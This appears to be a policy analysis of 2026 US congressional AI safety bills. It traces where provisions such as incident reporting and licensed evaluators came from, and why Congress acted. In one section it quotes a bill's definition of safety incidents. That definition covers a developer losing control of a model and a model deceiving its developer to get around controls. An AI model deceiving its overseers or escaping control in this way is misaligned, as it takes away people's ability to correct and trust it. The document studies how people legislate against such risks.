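Kingdon's theory fits this case fairly well. Congress had an urgent problem and several proposals but not the political will to act. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributes the lack of consensus partly to the president's opposition. It also can't have helped that Congress had only about a week between the resignation and the recess.

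### The bills after the November elections

None of the main bills had become law by early December. The table gives the last known position of each.

| Bill | Sponsors | What it would do | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Require risk plans, audits, incident reports and licensed evaluators | In House Energy and Commerce since July |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) | Moran (R) | Require reports of dangerous capabilities and security breaches | Introduced in June; no floor vote |
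| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Require companies to be able to shut down or throttle models | Introduced in July; no floor vote |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Require government testing before release | Introduced in 2025; no floor vote |
| Senate frontier AI draft | Klobuchar (D), Cruz (R), Thune (R) | Require reasonable precautions; let the government block models; override state laws | Still a draft in mid-November |
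| Senate kill switch bill | Kennedy (R) | Require a way to shut AI down | Planned for September 16; no timetable for a vote |
| Superintelligence ban | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI | Introduced; no timetable for a vote |
| Liability bill for AI agents | Hawley (R), Murphy (D) | Make developers and operators liable for hacking | Introduced by October 1; no known committee action |

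The FRONTIER Act's other sponsors include Republicans Erin Houchin and Scott Franklin and Democrat Scott Peters, and the House also referred the bill to the Science Committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*). In September, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that senators expected none of the Kennedy, Sanders and Hawley bills to advance. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) still described the main AI bills as waiting in committee. All of them will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, but sponsors can reintroduce the same text the next day.

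Democrats won control of both chambers in the elections of November 3, taking at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House seats from Republicans, according to Franzen's *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (2026). They plan to introduce many bills on AI and data centers in January, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). House Democrats have also discussed a select committee on AI with subpoena power. LaCasse reports that Bill Foster and Ted Lieu lead the effort and that Jeffries is open to it. Democrats on the committees that already oversee AI may resist, since they would have to share that oversight.

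In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) predicts that Congress will pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027. Hashim wrote the morning after the election, when Democrats looked likely to hold as many as 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats. With 56 senators, they would need only four Republicans to overcome a filibuster. Republicans also have less reason to fear the industry's political money, because Leading the Future lost the only competitive Senate race it entered.

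The president can still veto a bill, as *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026) notes. An override takes two thirds of each chamber, so even on Hashim's most favorable count Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. Trump's view therefore matters more than the size of the majority. Hashim thinks Trump might sign a bill because he hates losing and because AI companies are softening their opposition. *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026) reports that even Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition, has made that request. Trump's position has also shifted somewhat. Two weeks after the "hoax" post, he met AI executives, and the White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with the industry. These steps could lead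 to a law or persuade members that they no longer need one.

Twenty-six House members, seven of them Republicans, announced the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus on November 19. Its co-chairs are Moran and two Democrats, George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, reports that the caucus will bring in developers, independent experts and officials to brief members after an incident, and will help members who don't sit on the relevant committees. Zelizer's briefings on veterans' bills, which he gave for a caucus, won cosponsors, so the new caucus may be a good place for outside experts to offer help, even though a caucus can't mark up a bill. It could also shorten the delay between an incident and a bill if its members have agreed on a text before the incident.

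### Where the incident-reporting rule came from

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a "critical safety incident" as any of four events: someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or changes or steals them; harm results from a catastrophic risk; the developer loses control of the model; or the model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

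California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, has the same four parts in the same order and mostly the same words, including the exception for tests designed to provoke deception. Both texts also define a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Trahan's summary calls SB 53 a closely related law but doesn't mention copying. So much of the wording matches that the drafters almost certainly worked from SB 53 or a text based on it. The bill would stop California from adding new requirements on the same subject.

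The federal FRONTIER Act omits an important condition in California's law, which counts a loss of control as an incident only if it kills or injures someone. The federal bill would therefore more clearly cover a case like the Hugging Face break-in. Under California's law, a developer could argue that such a case wasn't an incident because nobody had been hurt, unless it also qualified as deception.

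SB 53 came partly from research. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier AI safety bill in 2024, he asked a group of academics led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to advise California. Their 2025 report recommended, among other things, a system for reporting harmful AI incidents, like those in other industries. Newsom's office said SB 53 built on the report. This may be the clearest case of research leading to a federal bill on AI risk, and it happened through state legislation rather than a briefing in Washington.

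California already had a law on incident reporting before the July break-in, and Moran had a bill. The break-in revealed a weakness in this approach, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed, and OpenAI didn't know about the break-in for about a week. Subramanyam's containment proposal addresses that weakness, which makes it the best example of an incident changing what a member of Congress wanted in a bill.

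### Where the licensed evaluators came from

The FRONTIER Act calls its licensed evaluators "independent verification organizations", or IVOs. California's SB 813, which Newsom had signed by early September 2026, uses the same name and requires a state agency to designate such organizations. A state senator introduced SB 813 in 2025 with the backing of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes this kind of oversight. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft came more than a year later.

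In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy their services. The government would set the desired outcome and check that the regulators achieved it, while the regulators competed to find good methods. The FRONTIER Act works in much the same way. A new Commerce Department official would license evaluators, the largest developers would have to hire one, and each evaluator would propose its own methods. The official would have to revoke an evaluator's license if new technology made its methods obsolete.

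This resemblance is weaker evidence than the shared wording in the incident definition, because others had also proposed private audits, including the Center for AI Policy in its 2025 model bill. The idea's origin is also hard to classify as research or industry, because Hadfield is an academic, while Clark worked at OpenAI and later helped found Anthropic.

A bill can also cite its source. S. 5616, introduced in the previous Congress, includes a finding that a Senate subcommittee heard testimony in September 2023 about extreme national security risks from advanced AI. The finding shows that the drafters knew of the testimony, but not that they would have written a different bill without it.

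The table grades each of these links by the kind of evidence behind it.

| From | To | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act | Documented: press coverage and the draft's contents |
| 2023 hearing testimony | S. 5616 | Documented: the bill mentions the testimony |
| California experts' report | SB 53 | Reported by an interested party: the governor's office |
| Hugging Face break-in | Proposed containment language | Reported by an interested party: Subramanyam |
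| Coxon's resignation | Senate frontier AI draft | Reported by interested parties: unnamed sources close to the talks |
| SB 53 | Incident definition in the FRONTIER Act | Inferred from nearly identical wording |
| SB 813 | Evaluators in the FRONTIER Act | Inferred from the shared name and a similar role |
| Clark and Hadfield's paper | Evaluators in the FRONTIER Act | Inferred from a similar design only |

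### Who may be an evaluator

The FRONTIER Act would require evaluators to show their independence from the AI industry and disclose their funding. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the details, which would determine what organizations can examine the largest developers.

ethanelasky (2026), in *On exporting agency to Washington, DC*, describes conditions that people involved in writing legislation mentioned in conversation at a November event. Evaluators might have to be for-profit companies. They might have to wait for a set period before hiring anyone who had left a leading AI company, even someone who owned no shares. They might also have to refuse money from funders with ties to those companies. Some combination of these rules could exclude METR, which helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Apollo Research, whose expert testified to Hawley's subcommittee.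 The account is second-hand, and ethanelasky could neither name the people nor share the drafts, so nobody should treat these conditions as part of a bill yet.

There is a serious argument for strict rules. An evaluator might be lenient with a company where its staff recently worked and might want to work again. And if Coefficient Giving pays for an evaluator, critics will bring up Dustin Moskovitz's early investment in Anthropic, as they did with Horizon's fellows. Even if an evaluator's tests are good, it won't be much use to Congress if both parties distrust it.

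But most people who know how to test frontier models learned it at the companies that build them. Requiring evaluators to be for-profit could also worsen the conflict of interest, because an evaluator that depends on fees has to please the developers who hire it. The bill lets each large developer choose and pay its own auditor, and forbids only a financial interest by either one in the other. An auditor's hope of being rehired seems a bigger problem than a donor's past investment.

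The bill includes some protection against lenient evaluators. An evaluator would lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately safe, unless it had pointed out the flaw and recommended a fix that the developer ignored. The Government Accountability Office would report each year on whether evaluators were independent of the industry. A further rule could bar people from assessing a former employer for a few years but let them assess its competitors, which would deal with the most obvious conflict of interest without losing their knowledge.

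A more basic difficulty is that nobody yet knows how to evaluate models properly. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, argues in its critique of a blueprint for federal regulation, apparently OpenAI's, that severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits would depend on methods that don't yet exist. Under the FRONTIER Act, evaluators would have to do something even harder than a safety test: judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Experts disagree enormously about the size of that risk, so two honest evaluators could reach opposite verdicts on the same model.

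### What made Congress act

The dates suggest that the incidents made existing proposals urgent and added a few new ones, such as containment rules, but the incidents don't explain most of what the bills contain. They are still the most popular explanation for the bills, and members give it themselves. Whitesides said when he launched the caucus that the incidents had "underscored the need" for Congress to understand the risks. But a sponsor who already wanted a bill also has good reason to tie it to the news.

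Sources said Coxon's resignation largely motivated the Senate bill, even though a resignation reveals much less than a break-in does. It may have mattered because it was a simple story about a person, or because the July break-in had already alarmed some members. The sources may also have exaggerated its role, since an alarming resignation is a more attractive explanation than months of negotiation. The senators hoped to introduce the bill within about a week, so they must already have had much of it ready.

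Public opinion helps explain why so many members wanted to act, but it doesn't explain the timing. In a Quinnipiac poll cited by Newsweek, 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI and 74% said they didn't trust the leaders of AI companies. Almost everyone supports guardrails if the question mentions no drawbacks, so a member can learn little from the first figure about how voters would react to a particular law. According to the caucus's press release, 43% of voters trusted neither party to manage AI, so both parties had something to gain from looking responsible.

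Party strategy shaped the bills more visibly. Many Republicans want to stop states from regulating AI, and a federal safety bill gives them a way to do it. When Rep. Jay Obernolte's office announced the FRONTIER Act, it stressed that a national standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules. Many safety advocates oppose giving up state rules in exchange for a federal bill. On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other groups in a letter asking Senate leaders for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. After the elections, Democrats have less need to accept the exchange, so they have a reason to wait until January.

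Some of the companies also wanted a law. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, publicly called for mandatory national standards on September 9, the day the company emailed congressional offices. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), industry groups as well as safety organizations endorsed the FRONTIER Act. OpenAI had just had an embarrassing incident, and a moderate federal law might protect it from stricter state laws. Its lobbying probably made it easier for Republicans to negotiate, but it can't have been decisive, since the talks stalled anyway.

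Years of briefings by advocates may well have prepared members to understand the incidents, and Kingdon thought this slow preparation was essential. Lieu and Moran, who acted quickly in July, had both taken an interest in AI risk before then. But that interest could explain both why they welcomed advocates and why they wrote bills, so it doesn't show that the briefings led to the bills. So far the public evidence supports only the conclusion that earlier work supplied the text, the incidents and warnings created the urgency, and party leaders decided whether any bill advanced.

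### What it would take to credit research

Showing that research produced a provision requires evidence that the research came first, that the drafters used it, and that they would otherwise have written something else. Dates can establish the first point, and nearly identical wording can be strong evidence of the second. The third is much harder to establish. Even without the California experts' report, for example, state legislators might have borrowed incident reporting from aviation or cybersecurity.

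The best evidence would be the successive drafts, with a record of who asked for each change. Congress's drafting lawyers keep those confidential, but a published text sometimes contains traces of an earlier draft. The FRONTIER Act numbers its definitions from 1 to 22, while its later sections refer to them by letter, so "subsection (l)" means the twelfth definition. Presumably an older version used letters, but this doesn't reveal who suggested any of the definitions. To learn that, researchers would have to interview the staff soon after the drafting, before they forgot or began to tell a neater story.

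Researchers could test the effect of the incidents more easily with public records. The AI Risk Evaluation Act and the AI Incident Reporting Act both existed before July, and Congress publishes the date each cosponsor signs. A jump in signatures soon after the Hugging Face disclosure or Coxon's resignation, with no similar jump for technology bills unrelated to AI, would be decent evidence that the event influenced legislators. If ControlAI and other advocates shared the dates of their briefings, researchers could also check whether the offices they had met signed sooner than others. They would have to account for the AI bills those offices had already supported.

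The next Congress will be another test of Kingdon's theory. If he is right, any AI safety law that passes in early 2027 will consist mostly of provisions already in print in 2026, such as California's definition of an incident. A law whose main provisions nobody had proposed before the elections would count against his theory, and against the advice to draft a text in advance.
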